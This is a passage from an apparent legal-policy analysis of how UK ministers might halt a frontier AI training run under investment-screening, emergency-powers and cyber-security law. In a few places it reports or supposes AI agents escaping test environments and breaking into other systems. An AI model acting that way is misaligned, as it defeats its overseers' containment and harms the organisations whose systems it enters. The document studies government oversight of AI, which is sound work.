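A company that wants to challenge an order must normally apply for judicial review within 28 days, instead of the usual three months. L1T, part of an investment group founded by Russian billionaires, challenged ministers' December 2022 order to sell Upp, a small British broadband company, arguing that the order was disproportionate. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2024 and gave ministers wide latitude on national security.

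With the Treasury's consent, the government can also give loans, guarantees or other financial help to a company affected by a final order. It must report to the Commons if the total reaches £100 million in a year. Offering to cover the cost of idle chips would make a pause easier to defend as proportionate.

### Does a developer of general-purpose models have to notify?

Ministers listed the 17 sensitive areas in notification regulations made under the Act in 2021. AI is one of them, but the entry covers only companies that do research into AI, or develop or produce things that use it, for one of three purposes: "the identification or tracking of objects, people or events", "advanced robotics" or "cyber security".

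A developer of general-purpose models can argue that it works for none of these purposes, because it built its model to do almost anything, even if the model may be able to recognise a face in a photograph or find a flaw in a program. The counter-argument is that the entry applies to any company whose activities include such work. A lab with one team that trains models to find security flaws or control robots is probably covered, and most large labs have such a team. A young company that has so far done only basic research might not be covered.

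The team also has to be in the UK, because the regulations count only activities that the company carries on there. An American lab with a sales office in London and all its security researchers in San Francisco would fall outside the AI entry.

None of this limits the power to call in deals, which applies to every sector. A gap in the entry means ministers may hear about a deal late or not at all.

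In July 2025 the government began a 12-week consultation on rewriting the entry. The proposal dropped companies that only use off-the-shelf AI in internal processes. It added the development of AI systems that creates or improves AI capabilities, speeds up computation, or results in technology unavailable to consumers. That would have covered frontier developers directly, whatever the purpose of their AI. The government's response to the consultation, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), records 25 comments on AI. Some respondents thought the new entry was too broad and wanted a threshold based on computing power.

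The government agreed to narrow the draft to focus on companies that "create or modify the AI systems themselves", and to exclude routine uses, routine testing and licensed third-party systems. It did not announce such a threshold, which officials could have used to identify buyers acquiring the capacity for a frontier run.

These changes need regulations to take effect, and none seem to have been made so far. The Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) said in July that the government intended to lay them before Parliament. In late September, *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, still described the changes as "subject to secondary legislation", so the 2021 wording was still the law at that point. Even once it is in force, the new entry will not change the number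 of notifications much. The government estimated that the whole package would lead to anything from about 35 more notifications a year to about 10 fewer, as Taylor Wessing (2026) reported.

### How often ministers intervene

The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, up 16% on the year before. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) breaks these down into 1,135 mandatory notifications, 147 voluntary ones and 42 made after the event. Officials finished reviewing 1,220 and called in 54 of them (4.4%). According to Bristows, they also called in six deals that nobody had notified, which they had found by monitoring the market. That made 60 call-ins.

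Most of those ended in clearance. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* counts 44 clearances, nine final orders and four deals that the parties withdrew. (These don't add up to 60 because some cases run from one year into the next.)

AI was a minor part of this work. The three areas linked to the most notifications were defence (58%), military and dual-use technology (23%) and critical government suppliers (20%), and a single deal can count in several areas. AI's share was therefore at most about 20%. AI was also not among the leading areas for final orders, which were advanced materials (five orders), data infrastructure (three), and military and dual-use technology (two).

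Only one of the nine orders was a prohibition. It stopped a joint venture between Versarien, a British graphene company, and a Chinese materials company from acquiring Versarien's assets. The other eight let the deals go ahead on conditions. According to White & Case's *UK FDI*, typical conditions require security measures for buildings, staff and data, or notice to the government before certain actions. Katten also lists limits on transferring intellectual property or data.

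Ministers can use the Act to block licences as well as takeovers. The first deal they blocked, in July 2022, was a licence that would have let a Beijing company use the University of Manchester's vision-sensing technology, a type of camera chip that processes images as it captures them. No company would have changed hands, and the university would have kept ownership of the technology. Ministers objected to what the licensee might build with it, including military capabilities.

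Newport Wafer Fab, a semiconductor factory in Wales, is the best-known case. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, held 14% of it and bought the rest in July 2021. Ministers called in the deal in May 2022 and that November ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the factory. Vishay, an American company, eventually bought it. Almost six months passed between the call-in and the order, longer than the entire run in case A, and the factory kept making chips during that time.

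Orders can also control how a business operates after a sale. In 2025 ministers let a buyer take over Oxford Nanoscience but required it to keep manufacturing in and supplying from the UK, according to RUSI. If ministers can require one company to continue an activity as a condition of a deal, they can presumably require another to suspend one. However, none of these orders stopped an AI developer from training, and no court has yet considered an order that did.

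### Would the risk come from the deal?

A final order must address a risk that "has arisen from the trigger event" or would arise from it. This requirement is the main obstacle to using the Act to halt a training run, even when there has been a deal.

If a fund linked to a hostile state bought 30% of a British lab, the purchase would create a risk of the fund stealing the model weights or steering the lab's research. Ministers could block the purchase or keep the fund's people out of the data centre. They would struggle to justify also stopping the training, because the lab was already doing it before the fund invested and a less intrusive remedy would address the new risk.

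Suppose ministers fear the model itself, because it might help anyone to build a biological weapon. That risk would exist whoever owned the shares. A government lawyer could fairly reply that the fund's money made the run possible, so the risk did arise from the deal. But the trigger event is gaining control, and a lender who provided the same money without any control would not have triggered the Act. A court might well think that ministers were using a law about ownership to regulate research.

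The argument is considerably stronger for assets. Under the Act, control of an asset means the ability to use it, so the natural concern is what the buyer will do with it. The Manchester order rested on that kind of concern. If a company acquires 100,000 advanced chips to train a dangerous model, the risk follows directly from its new ability to use them, and an order not to use them for that purpose is a direct remedy. This would be a novel use of the Act. The government's published policy is to call in asset deals less often than company deals, and ministers must have regard to that policy, but the Act expressly says that the policy doesn't limit the power.

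### Four events that might open the door

A funding round often isn't a trigger event. An investor who puts £1 billion into a company worth £4 billion beforehand ends up with 20%. To pass the 25% threshold, that investor would need to put in more than £1.33 billion, and large rounds usually have several investors. The resulting fall in the founders' stakes isn't a trigger event either. A board seat or a veto over strategy might amount to material influence, in which case ministers could call the round in even though nobody had to notify it. If an investor gained such influence over Ineffable Intelligence in the funding reported in April 2026, and ministers learned of it then, their deadline for calling it in passed in October.

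**The purchase of a data centre** is easier to bring under the Act. A buyer of the land and buildings gains control of an asset, while the shareholding thresholds apply to a buyer of the company that owns them. Notification is mandatory today mainly where the company handles data for public bodies. The planned reform would extend the requirement to companies that run data centres for others, whatever the size of the site. The government rejected a minimum size, partly because one buyer might buy many small sites.

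Conditions on the sale could limit who may train in the building in future. They would apply less readily to a tenant already training there at the time of the sale, because a change of landlord does not make the training itself more dangerous. The new landlord might try to steal the tenant's weights, and ministers could guard against that.

A licence of weights works much like the Manchester case. The licensee gains the right to use valuable information, so ministers can block the licence or limit what the licensee does. If the licensee planned to start from those weights and train them further, an order could stop that second run before it began. It would not affect the developer that made the weights in the first place, which has gained control of nothing. (One might argue that a developer gains control of a new asset each time it saves a checkpoint. But the Act requires somebody to acquire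 a right or interest, and a court is unlikely to accept that a company acquires its own work from itself.)

The last event, a long lease of chips, may be the most useful to ministers. A lease gives the customer a right to use moveable property, so it easily fits the definition if the customer gets a particular set of machines for several months. An ordinary cloud contract is less certain, because the provider may promise only a quantity of computing and remain free to choose the machines. The customer has then arguably bought a service. But the Act also covers a right that lets somebody "direct or control how the asset is used", which reasonably describes what a cloud customer does with a dedicated cluster. A cloud customer never takes possession of the chips, but this matters much less here than under the Export Control Act, where it was a serious difficulty.

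Ministers can also require a person to provide information that ministers need for their functions under the Act, provided the demand is proportionate. They could use this power to find out about such leases, for example by requiring a British data-centre operator to disclose who has rented its largest clusters.

### Why Google DeepMind is out of reach

Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up with a few dozen researchers, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The Act didn't exist then, and ministers can't use it on the deal now. If a foreign company tried to buy Britain's leading AI lab today, the government would almost certainly scrutinise the purchase closely.

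The Act came into force on 4 January 2022. It covers only trigger events on or after 12 November 2020, the day after the government introduced the bill, so it doesn't cover Google's purchase of DeepMind almost seven years earlier. Ministers could deal with Newport Wafer Fab and Upp, which both changed hands in 2021, because the Act reaches back to that date. They have until 3 January 2027 to call in deals made between that date and the Act's commencement that they didn't know about when it came into force.

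For later deals, ministers have five years from the event to call them in, but only six months once they know about it. The five-year limit doesn't apply if the buyer should have notified the deal and didn't. A lab can sell a controlling stake while it is small and harmless, clear the process, and train a frontier model under the same owner three years later, well after the six months have ended.

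Google could still create a new trigger event unintentionally by moving its DeepMind shares from one subsidiary to another. The second subsidiary would gain control, and the Act currently covers such internal reorganisations, though the government plans to exempt them from mandatory notification. But it would be very hard to show that the move had created a risk to national security, because Google already controls the lab, the staff and the chips. Google can also increase the size of its training runs without anyone gaining control of the company.

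### The four cases

In case A, ministers' power to stop the run depends on how the company got its chips. If it bought or leased them recently, and ministers learned of the deal less than six months ago, they could call in the deal on day 20 and make an interim order the same day. The company would stop training, keep its checkpoint where it was, and go to court to argue that ministers were misusing a takeover law. It would have a respectable case, but the order would normally bind it until a judge decided otherwise. If the chips arrived in stages under one deal, the deal counts as taking place on the last day, which gives ministers more time under the five-year limit.

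The Act cannot stop a training run if the company already has the chips, money and staff it needs, and ministers have either cleared the chip purchase or are too late to review it. Nobody is then acquiring anything, so ministers would have to wait for the next investor or delivery of chips, which may come after the run has ended.

Case B, the foreign lab that rents British chips, suits the Act best. The rental is recent almost by definition, and both the chips and the operator who would receive the order are in the UK. If the lab has links to a hostile state, ministers can make a conventional case that this customer should not have so much computing power. If it is a well-known American company, they would need to explain why renting the chips to it creates a risk, and would again have to argue about the model itself. The lab could also move its checkpoint to another country. An order could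 forbid that if the lab carries on business in the UK, and renting a large cluster here may well count as doing so.

In Case C, the Act could apply to some arrangements but not others. A London start-up that rents a cluster in Iowa uses a foreign asset in connection with activities in the UK, so the lease could be a trigger event. An order could bind the start-up's conduct in Iowa because it is a UK company. Ineffable Intelligence's arrangement with Google Cloud might fall into this category, depending on the contract. Google DeepMind falls outside it, for the reasons above.

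The Act could give the government some legal power even in Case D, where a foreign lab trains on foreign chips. Acquiring more than 25% of an American lab with British customers would be a trigger event under the Act. If the lab also carried on business in the UK, a final order could in theory restrict what it did in Texas. A minister would be very unlikely to try this. The American government would object strongly, and if the lab refused to comply, British officials could only collect penalties from its assets in London.

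## Civil Contingencies Act 2004: temporary emergency regulations

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which no government has ever used, lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do. Ministers can use it even if no company is being taken over and nothing is being exported. They could ban a named training run, seize the chips and send officials into the building, all on the same day. But they must be satisfied that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. That test may be hard to meet, because a run in progress has usually harmed nobody. The regulations also expire after 30 days, and breaking them carries at most three months in prison.

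### What counts as an emergency

The Act recognises three kinds of emergency:

- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare in the UK or in one of its nations or regions;
- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to the environment there;
- war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the security of the UK.

An event or situation threatens human welfare only if it involves, causes or may cause loss of life, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption of communications, transport, health services or the supply of money, food, water, energy or fuel. The environmental harms are contamination with biological, chemical or radioactive matter, and damage to plant or animal life.

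Most of the disasters that people fear from AI would meet the Act's definition of an emergency, including an engineered virus or an attack on the electricity grid or the banks. Mass unemployment and election manipulation by a model would not. Losing control of an AI system isn't listed in the definition either, so ministers would have to say what harm might follow, such as a power cut.

The security category is much narrower than "national security" in the export and investment Acts, because it covers only war and terrorism. A foreign spy's theft of model weights is neither, although ministers could rely on what the thief might do with the weights. Terrorism also requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, so most AI accidents would not qualify.

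Ministers can add to the list of harms if both Houses of Parliament approve in advance, but only by naming another supply, system, facility or service whose disruption would count. They could add disruption to cloud computing, for example, but not the training of a dangerous model, because training does not in itself disrupt anything.

### Who can act, and on what conditions

The King normally makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, on ministers' advice at a meeting of the Privy Council. If waiting for that meeting might cause serious damage, or seriously obstruct efforts to prevent it, a senior minister, such as the Prime Minister or any Secretary of State, can make the regulations alone. A developer can copy a checkpoint abroad in a couple of hours, so a minister who wanted to stop a run could probably justify acting alone.

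Section 21 of the Civil Contingencies Act sets three conditions:

1. An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
2. New provision is necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of it.
3. The need for that provision is urgent.

Ministers do not have to try every other law before they can call emergency regulations necessary. According to the Act and its explanatory notes, it is enough that relying on existing law would risk serious delay, that ministers can't establish whether it applies without the same risk, or that it might not be effective enough.

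The rule about doubtful law is useful to a minister who wants to stop a training run, because the other powers are so uncertain. If government lawyers can't say whether a court would let the National Security and Investment Act stop a run, that doubt helps to justify emergency regulations. But where another power plainly works, ministers would struggle to show that they need emergency regulations. Alistair Carmichael, a Liberal Democrat MP, proposed removing the rule in February 2004 to probe its purpose, as TheyWorkForYou's *Conditions for making emergency regulations* (2004) records, but the rule stayed in.

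### What the regulations can do

Emergency regulations can contain any provision that an Act of Parliament could make, if the minister is satisfied that it is appropriate for dealing with the emergency. The Act gives a long list of examples. The most relevant ones would let regulations:

- prohibit specified activities;
- requisition, confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation;
- let a minister, or any other specified person, give written or spoken orders;
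- suspend or change other Acts;
- give a court or tribunal new jurisdiction;
- let the Defence Council authorise the use of the armed forces.

This detail would help ministers in court. The Treasury lost the Ahmed case because it had only general words to rely on, whereas in the 2004 Act Parliament expressly authorised drastic measures, including taking property without payment. A company would have a better chance arguing that there was no emergency than that the regulations exceeded the Act's powers.

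### The limits

Each provision must be proportionate to the part of the emergency it addresses. The regulations must open with a statement that describes the emergency and declares that the minister is satisfied that the provisions are proportionate, the three conditions are met and the regulations are compatible with human rights. Regulations can't amend the Human Rights Act or Part 2, introduce conscription or ban strikes.

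A court can quash emergency regulations that breach human rights, even if the regulations change an Act of Parliament. Ministers must have regard to the importance of Parliament and the higher courts being able to hear proceedings about the regulations, so ministers could hardly use them to prevent judicial review.

Parliament has more control here than over a control order:

| Time | What happens |
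|---|---|
| Before the regulations are made | Ministers consult the devolved governments affected, unless it is too urgent |
| As soon as reasonably practicable afterwards | A senior minister lays the regulations before Parliament |
| Within five days of making them | Parliament meets, even if it was due to be away for longer |
| Within seven days of laying them | Both Houses approve the regulations, or they lapse |
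| After 30 days | The regulations lapse in any case |

A summer recess therefore gives ministers no extra time. If both Houses agree, they can end the regulations early or change the wording, though Parliament normally can't amend regulations. The Act doesn't provide for recalling a dissolved Parliament, so in the weeks before a general election ministers might have to keep making new regulations until the new Parliament met.

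The Act sets no limit on renewals. Ministers can make a new set of regulations when the old one lapses, but they must meet all the conditions again and win two more votes.

### Why no government has used Part 2

In July 2026 the Security Minister, Angela Eagle, told a House of Lords committee that she did not think anyone had used the emergency powers "in this form". Roger Hargreaves, the Cabinet Office official in charge of civil contingencies, agreed, according to the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). He traced the powers to the Emergency Powers Act 1920, which made the regulations of the First World War a permanent part of British law. Governments used that Act repeatedly between the wars, mainly against strikes.

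The government did not use Part 2 for Covid-19, although the disease seemed a clear case for it because it killed people and overwhelmed health services. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs in March 2020 that the legal advice was against using it, because the government had known about the problem early enough to legislate. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act that month. Ministers made the lockdown rules for England under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which gave Parliament 28 days to approve them instead of the seven allowed under Part 2.

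The legal advice is open to question. Section 21 compares emergency regulations with "existing legislation", not with a new Act that Parliament might pass, and the 2004 Act does not require an emergency to be unexpected. Critics, including the former Supreme Court judge Lord Sumption, thought ministers preferred a law with weaker scrutiny. *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* (Mason, 2026) says people in Whitehall still disagree about the reason for ministers' choice.

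Mason also cites the legal scholar Clive Walker's 2014 explanation that politicians dislike admitting that a crisis may be beyond their control and are reluctant to submit to the Act's checks. Parliament has to approve each set of regulations within seven days of laying, and the set then lasts for up to 30 days. Mason overstates these checks by describing them as parliamentary renewal every seven days.

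The decision not to use Part 2 for Covid-19 is a bad precedent for using it against AI. Ministers have discussed the dangers of frontier models for years and have not introduced the bill they promised in 2024. A developer would argue that if the government had known about Covid-19 for too long to use Part 2, it has known about frontier AI for far longer than that. Ministers could reply that they knew about the general danger but not about the particular model, which is a good answer if the evidence is new and specific.

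Many experts consider Part 2 inadequate for a war with a major power, according to Mason. By the end of the Second World War, the government had made 377 Defence Regulations, one of which allowed the death penalty for looting. Part 2 regulations can impose no more than three months in prison and need a new vote every month. Hargreaves told the committee that in a war the government would ask Parliament for separate powers. The government has also promised a defence readiness bill to prepare the economy for conflict, but the House of Lords Library notes that ministers have not yet introduced it.

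One minister can sign regulations under Part 2 within hours, so it is less obviously too slow. The delay is more likely to come from working out what to put in them. The British government entered the Second World War with a War Book that gave every department detailed instructions, and even that did not work as planned. Ronald Wells, a Home Office official, concluded that people who had never dealt with it could not simply pick it up and use it. Lawyers drafting the first emergency regulations on AI would have no precedent under Part 2 to copy.

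The Lords committee says in *Are we ready?* (2026) that most British plans assume one emergency at a time and would cope badly with several that overlap or trigger one another. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, quotes the committee as saying that the government's legislative programme "is not keeping pace" with the problems the inquiry found. An AI-driven attack on several networks could easily cause overlapping emergencies of this kind.

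### Can a run that has harmed nobody be an emergency?

A government lawyer would start with the Act's definition of an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage, even if the damage itself would come later. On this reading, a training run that threatens such damage is an emergency already occurring, so ministers do not need to rely on the words "about to occur".

If water were seeping through a cracked dam above a town, ministers could surely order people out of their homes before the dam burst and anyone was hurt. The Act lets regulations "prevent" the effects of an emergency, which would make little sense if ministers had to wait for those effects. Ready Scotland, the Scottish Government's guidance on emergencies, says ministers can use the powers before an expected emergency to prevent or limit it.

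The company would answer that this reading is too broad. A nuclear power station or a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses also creates a situation that could cause serious damage, and nobody thinks ministers can control either by emergency regulations. The company would say that "threatens" must mean something more imminent and more likely than "could one day cause", because otherwise the words "about to occur" would add almost nothing.

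The company could also argue that a training run would hurt people only if four things happened: the training succeeded, the model had a dangerous ability, somebody misused it (or the model acted harmfully on its own), and the safeguards failed. If these were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of harm would be one in sixteen, or about 6%. In ordinary English, an event with a 6% chance of happening within a few months is not "about to occur".

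But a low probability alone doesn't rule out emergency regulations when the damage would be very large, and a judge would probably accept that. A 6% chance that a dam will burst tonight would be enough to evacuate the town. The evidence for the dam is stronger, though, because engineers can inspect it and know how cracked dams fail. The 6% for the training run comes from four invented numbers, and specialists could defend anything from almost zero to well over half.

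The timing requirement is also harder for the government to meet. On day 20 of a 90-day run, the finished model is still ten weeks away. The government would say that it must act now because no later order could recover stolen or published weights. That is a good argument that the need is urgent, but it does not show that the emergency is about to occur, and the Act requires both.

The legal case for an order therefore improves as the order becomes less useful. By day 85 the government could much more easily argue that the danger was close, but the company would have done 94% of the training and might already have a checkpoint almost as dangerous as the final model.

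No court has ruled on these questions, so any prediction is rough. Judges would decide for themselves what "about to occur" means. They would probably uphold regulations against a run if ministers had specific evidence that serious harm could follow within days or a few weeks, but probably not if ministers relied on a forecast about an untested model still ten weeks from completion.

### Three sets of facts

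| What ministers know | Is there an emergency? | Is the need urgent? | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model is already attacking infrastructure | Yes, it is occurring | Yes | Ministers win, if the run they stop is connected with the attack |
| Credible evidence suggests that a run will produce a dangerous system | Arguable, depending on how close and how likely the harm is | Probably, if the company refuses to pause | Could go either way |
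| Experts are worried about frontier progress in general | No | No | Ministers lose |

Ministers can clearly use Part 2 if a model is already disrupting hospitals or the electricity supply. The model might still be in training, since some developers give unfinished models tools. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have admitted that AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other companies' systems.

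Even then, regulations must deal with an aspect or effect of the emergency. If a finished model is carrying out the attack, ministers can switch it off, but they can't automatically stop the same company from training its successor. They would need to show a connection between the two, such as the attacking model controlling the chips used for the new run.

Whether credible evidence of a future danger is enough depends on the details. Suppose that AISI tests a checkpoint on day 18 and finds that the model can, without human help, break into the systems that control the power grid. The company plans to connect the model to the internet next week for further training, and refuses to wait. Two of the four uncertain steps are then much less uncertain, because the model has the ability and will soon have a route to its targets. Ministers would have a strong case that an emergency was about to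 occur.

Ministers might still lose on proportionality, because keeping the model off the internet would deal with that danger and let the run continue. To justify stopping it altogether, they would need evidence that the company could not keep the model isolated or protect the weights from theft. If their only evidence were a trend line suggesting that a model of this size would be good at hacking, they would struggle to meet even the first condition.

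General concern about AI would not justify emergency regulations, because ministers would have to identify an event or situation that is close to causing serious damage. Their descriptions of the risk would count against them. In a written answer of February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said the 2025 National Risk Register referred to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk, which is the government's term for a continuing, long-term problem rather than a sudden event. The following month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that many experts take the possibility of losing control of advanced AI seriously, according to Parallel Parliament. Their concern may be a good reason to pass a law, but it doesn't show that an emergency is imminent.

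### Case A: what the regulations would have to say

If ministers had evidence as strong as the AISI test result on day 20 of case A, they could act that day. The regulations would begin with the required statement and name the region where the site is. They would then need to do roughly the following:

1. Forbid the company and the operator of the chips to continue this run, or to use its checkpoints for any other training. A ban on "AI training" would also stop university projects and small companies, and would be hard to defend as proportionate.
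2. Allow a controlled shutdown, so that staff can save a final checkpoint and keep the cooling on.
3. Forbid anyone to copy, move or delete the weights.
4. Let the Secretary of State give further orders, and let named AISI staff enter the building, read the logs and check that the chips have stopped. This would be a new role for AISI.
5. Let officials cut the power or take control of the chips if the company disobeys.
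6. Protect the operator from being sued for breaking its contract with the company.
7. Make it an offence to break the rules or disobey an order.
8. Require a minister to appoint a coordinator for the region. The Act insists on this, even if the emergency concerns one building.

The Act allows ministers to take property without paying for it. They would still be wise to provide compensation, because a court is more likely to find a measure proportionate if the company receives some compensation for its losses.

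The regulations could forbid anyone in Britain to send the checkpoint abroad, but probably couldn't stop the company from restarting the run in Norway if a copy was already there. The Act requires the regulations to specify the parts of the UK where they have effect, and the only places it mentions outside the UK are some sea areas. An interim order under the National Security and Investment Act can apply to a British company's conduct anywhere in the world, so ministers might want to use both powers if the company had recently acquired its chips.

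#### How many renewals

Covering a full 90-day run takes three sets of regulations, the first and two renewals. Case A, where 70 days remain, also needs three. If a minister made the first set on day 20, it would last until the end of day 49, the second until the end of day 79, and the third until the end of day 109.

However, the regulations would only pause the run. On day 110 the company would still have a checkpoint and 70 days of training left, so it could finish around day 180. With two renewals, the regulations would have delayed the run by three months. To stop it for a year, ministers would need 13 sets of regulations and 26 votes in Parliament.

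Each renewal would also be harder to justify than the last. By the third month, ministers would be claiming that an emergency had been imminent since day 20. They could fairly argue that the danger would return as soon as the ban lapsed, but a judge would ask why they had not used the time to pass an Act. In practice, the regulations would pause the run until Parliament could pass one.

A 30-day power can have a lasting result, because the lapse of regulations does not undo what officials have already done under them. If officials confiscate the chips or destroy the weights on day 25, the company does not get them back on day 50. A lawyer might dispute whether weights are property, but the drives that hold them certainly are. Destroying the weights would be very hard to justify as proportionate if they could still be frozen instead.

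#### Whether the penalty would deter

Regulations can create only minor offences, which magistrates try without a jury. The maximum penalty is three months in prison and a level 5 fine, which has been unlimited in England and Wales since 2015 but is still £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

If each of the 100,000 chips costs £1.50 an hour to own or rent (an assumed figure), leaving them idle would cost the company £3.6 million a day, or £5,000 every two minutes. The total would be £108 million over one 30-day set of regulations and £252 million over the 70 days left in the run. An unlimited fine could in theory match these sums, but magistrates rarely impose fines in the millions, and any trial would probably take place after the run had finished.

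The threat of prison would worry directors more, though three months is short compared with the five years available under the National Security and Investment Act or the ten under export law. The cap on penalties applies only to criminal offences, so ministers could try to add a large civil penalty, but a court might see that as an attempt to get round the cap. The Attorney General could also ask the High Court for an injunction. Breaching it would be contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison.

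The weak penalties matter less than they would under another law, because officials could enter the site and turn off the chips themselves instead of relying on the company to obey. But if the company had already sent the checkpoint abroad, officials would have nothing left to seize, and the company's directors would face at most three months in prison.

### Cases B to D

In case B, where a foreign lab rents chips in Britain, the regulations would work at least as well as in case A. They could order the British operator to disconnect its customer and keep the weights where they are. The operator would have little reason to resist if the regulations protected it from breach of contract claims. Ministers would not have to find a recent acquisition or argue about whether the lab had exported anything.

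The evidence would be the harder part. A foreign lab might not have given AISI access to its models, and the operator may know little beyond how much power its customer uses. Ministers might therefore have enough information to be worried but not enough to show that an emergency was about to occur.

In case C, staff in London train a model on chips abroad. The emergency can be outside the UK as long as it threatens serious damage in the UK, so regulations could ban the London staff from working on the run. But a control order under the Export Control Act could impose the same ban just as quickly, for up to 12 months and with much heavier penalties. Ministers would find it hard to explain why they also needed emergency regulations.

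Ministers could not stop the run in case D, where a foreign lab uses foreign chips. They could only prepare for what it might produce, for instance by ordering British networks to block traffic from the finished model or ordering power companies to disconnect vulnerable equipment from the internet.

### What ministers have said about AI

No minister appears to have said publicly whether Part 2 covers an AI emergency. When MPs debated national emergencies on 2 June 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who was promoting the last-resort powers, said there was "no big red button to shut down a data centre". The Cabinet Office minister James Frith, whose department is responsible for the 2004 Act, talked in reply about Britain's access to AI capabilities and did not mention the Act, according to Westminster Brief's *Preparedness for National Emergencies* (2026). He was short of time and reading from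 prepared remarks, so his silence does not prove much.

Sobel was right that no standing mechanism exists, but he overstated the case if he meant that ministers would have no legal power in a catastrophe. Part 2 would let them close a data centre that was the source of a serious attack.

The government opposed Sobel's idea in September. Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* that the Cabinet Office had said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". It argued that blocking dangerous models in Britain would achieve little if they remained available or developers built them elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC. The company in case A would certainly quote this argument in court, because a measure that achieves little is hard to defend as proportionate. Ministers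 would have to show that stopping this particular run would make a difference.

Hargreaves, the official in charge of the Act, told the Lords committee that officials were examining whether the government needs to be able to step in "if a business is doing something that might lead to an emergency". He was talking about businesses in general, but a company training a dangerous model could fit that description. If officials are still examining this, ministers can't safely assume that Part 2 already lets them step in.

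The government is reviewing the Act and plans to publish the results in 2027. In its *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), the Cabinet Office asked the public whether the definition of an emergency in Part 1 still matches their understanding. That definition lists the same harms to human welfare as Part 2. Any change to the Act would need new legislation.

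## Cyber Security and Resilience Bill: directions to data centres and AI suppliers

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would give ministers a permanent power to send orders to the companies that run Britain's larger data centres. Ministers could use it only when a compromise of a computer network, or the threat of one, puts national security at risk, but they would not need an emergency or a recent change of ownership. A training run that goes to plan does not compromise a network, so a minister who wanted to stop it would have to point to a related danger, such as a foreign state stealing the model's weights.

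### Where the bill stands

The government introduced the bill in November 2025. The Commons passed it on 16 June 2026 without a vote on the bill as a whole, according to a summary on MP Valerie Vaz's website, and a Lords committee began going through it line by line on 1 September. Narayan told MPs on 12 October that it was still in the Lords (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026), and the government tabled another amendment a week later. The Commons must agree to any changes the Lords make.

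The power to give orders would not come into force at Royal Assent. Ministers have to bring it into force by regulations, and they plan to make further regulations on penalties first, according to the UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities*. A minister facing case A in December 2026 would therefore almost certainly have to use another law.

### Which data centres and suppliers it covers

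The bill extends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which set security duties for companies in drinking water, transport, energy, health and some digital services. A network and information system is, roughly, a set of connected computers and the data on them.

Under the bill, a data centre would count as an essential service if its computing equipment can draw at least 1 megawatt. The threshold is 10 megawatts for an "enterprise" data centre, which a company runs only for its own needs. Operators would have to manage security risks, report serious incidents within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise them.

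The site in case A, at 100 megawatts, is far above both thresholds. A developer could not realistically stay below them, because at case A's ratio of chips to power, an enterprise site just under 10 megawatts would need about two and a half years for the same run. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal from Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, to let Ofcom bring smaller data centres into scope if their failure would do serious harm. That might matter for a small site that serves hospitals, but it would hardly affect frontier training.

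These duties concern the security of the building and its networks. An operator doesn't have to tell Ofcom which customers are training models or how large the runs are. Incident reports might reveal some of this, because the bill's definition of a data centre incident includes events that "could have had" a significant impact. If a model in training broke out of its test environment and staff caught it in time, the operator might have to report it. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative peer, has proposed deleting the words "could have had".

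A regulator can also bring a supplier under the same regime by designating it as critical. This applies only if the supplier sells directly to a regulated company and relies on network and information systems to do so. The regulator must also think that an incident affecting those systems could disrupt an essential or digital service enough to significantly affect the economy or daily life.

An AI developer could meet that test if, for example, several power companies relied on its model to balance the grid. But designation depends on what the developer already supplies. The start-up in case A has no customers for a model that is 22% trained, so no regulator could designate it on that basis. Lord Ravensdale, another crossbencher, wants to narrow the test further, so that a regulator could not designate a supplier merely because one essential service depends on it.

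The bill does not otherwise list developers of AI models. It covers "relevant digital services", which are online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. Kidron and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to add "an AI product or service". Their stated aim was to find out whether the definition already includes generative models. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet might count as a cloud provider, but one that has released nothing almost certainly would not.

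### National security directions

Part 4 of the bill lets the Secretary of State give a national security direction to a regulated company if they consider that a "security or operational compromise" of a relevant network and information system, or the threat of one, creates a risk to national security. The direction must also be necessary and proportionate. The word "operational" suggests that a serious malfunction would count as well as an attack.

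Ministers can direct three groups of companies: operators of essential services (including data centres), the larger digital service providers and managed service providers (which run IT systems for other companies), and designated critical suppliers. Some are foreign companies that serve British customers. The government amended the bill in June so that ministers can send notices about directions to their UK representatives.

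A direction can require the company to do or not do something within a set time. The government's example is an order to search a network for a hostile state's hackers. In Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026), Narayan told MPs that a direction could also require a company to "cease using and isolate an AI model".

Ministers could act quickly. They must normally consult the company first, but not if they think this would harm national security. They must send Parliament a copy of the direction, with exceptions for security and commercial confidentiality, but Parliament doesn't vote on it, whereas emergency regulations soon lapse unless both Houses approve them. Ministers can also order the company to keep the direction secret.

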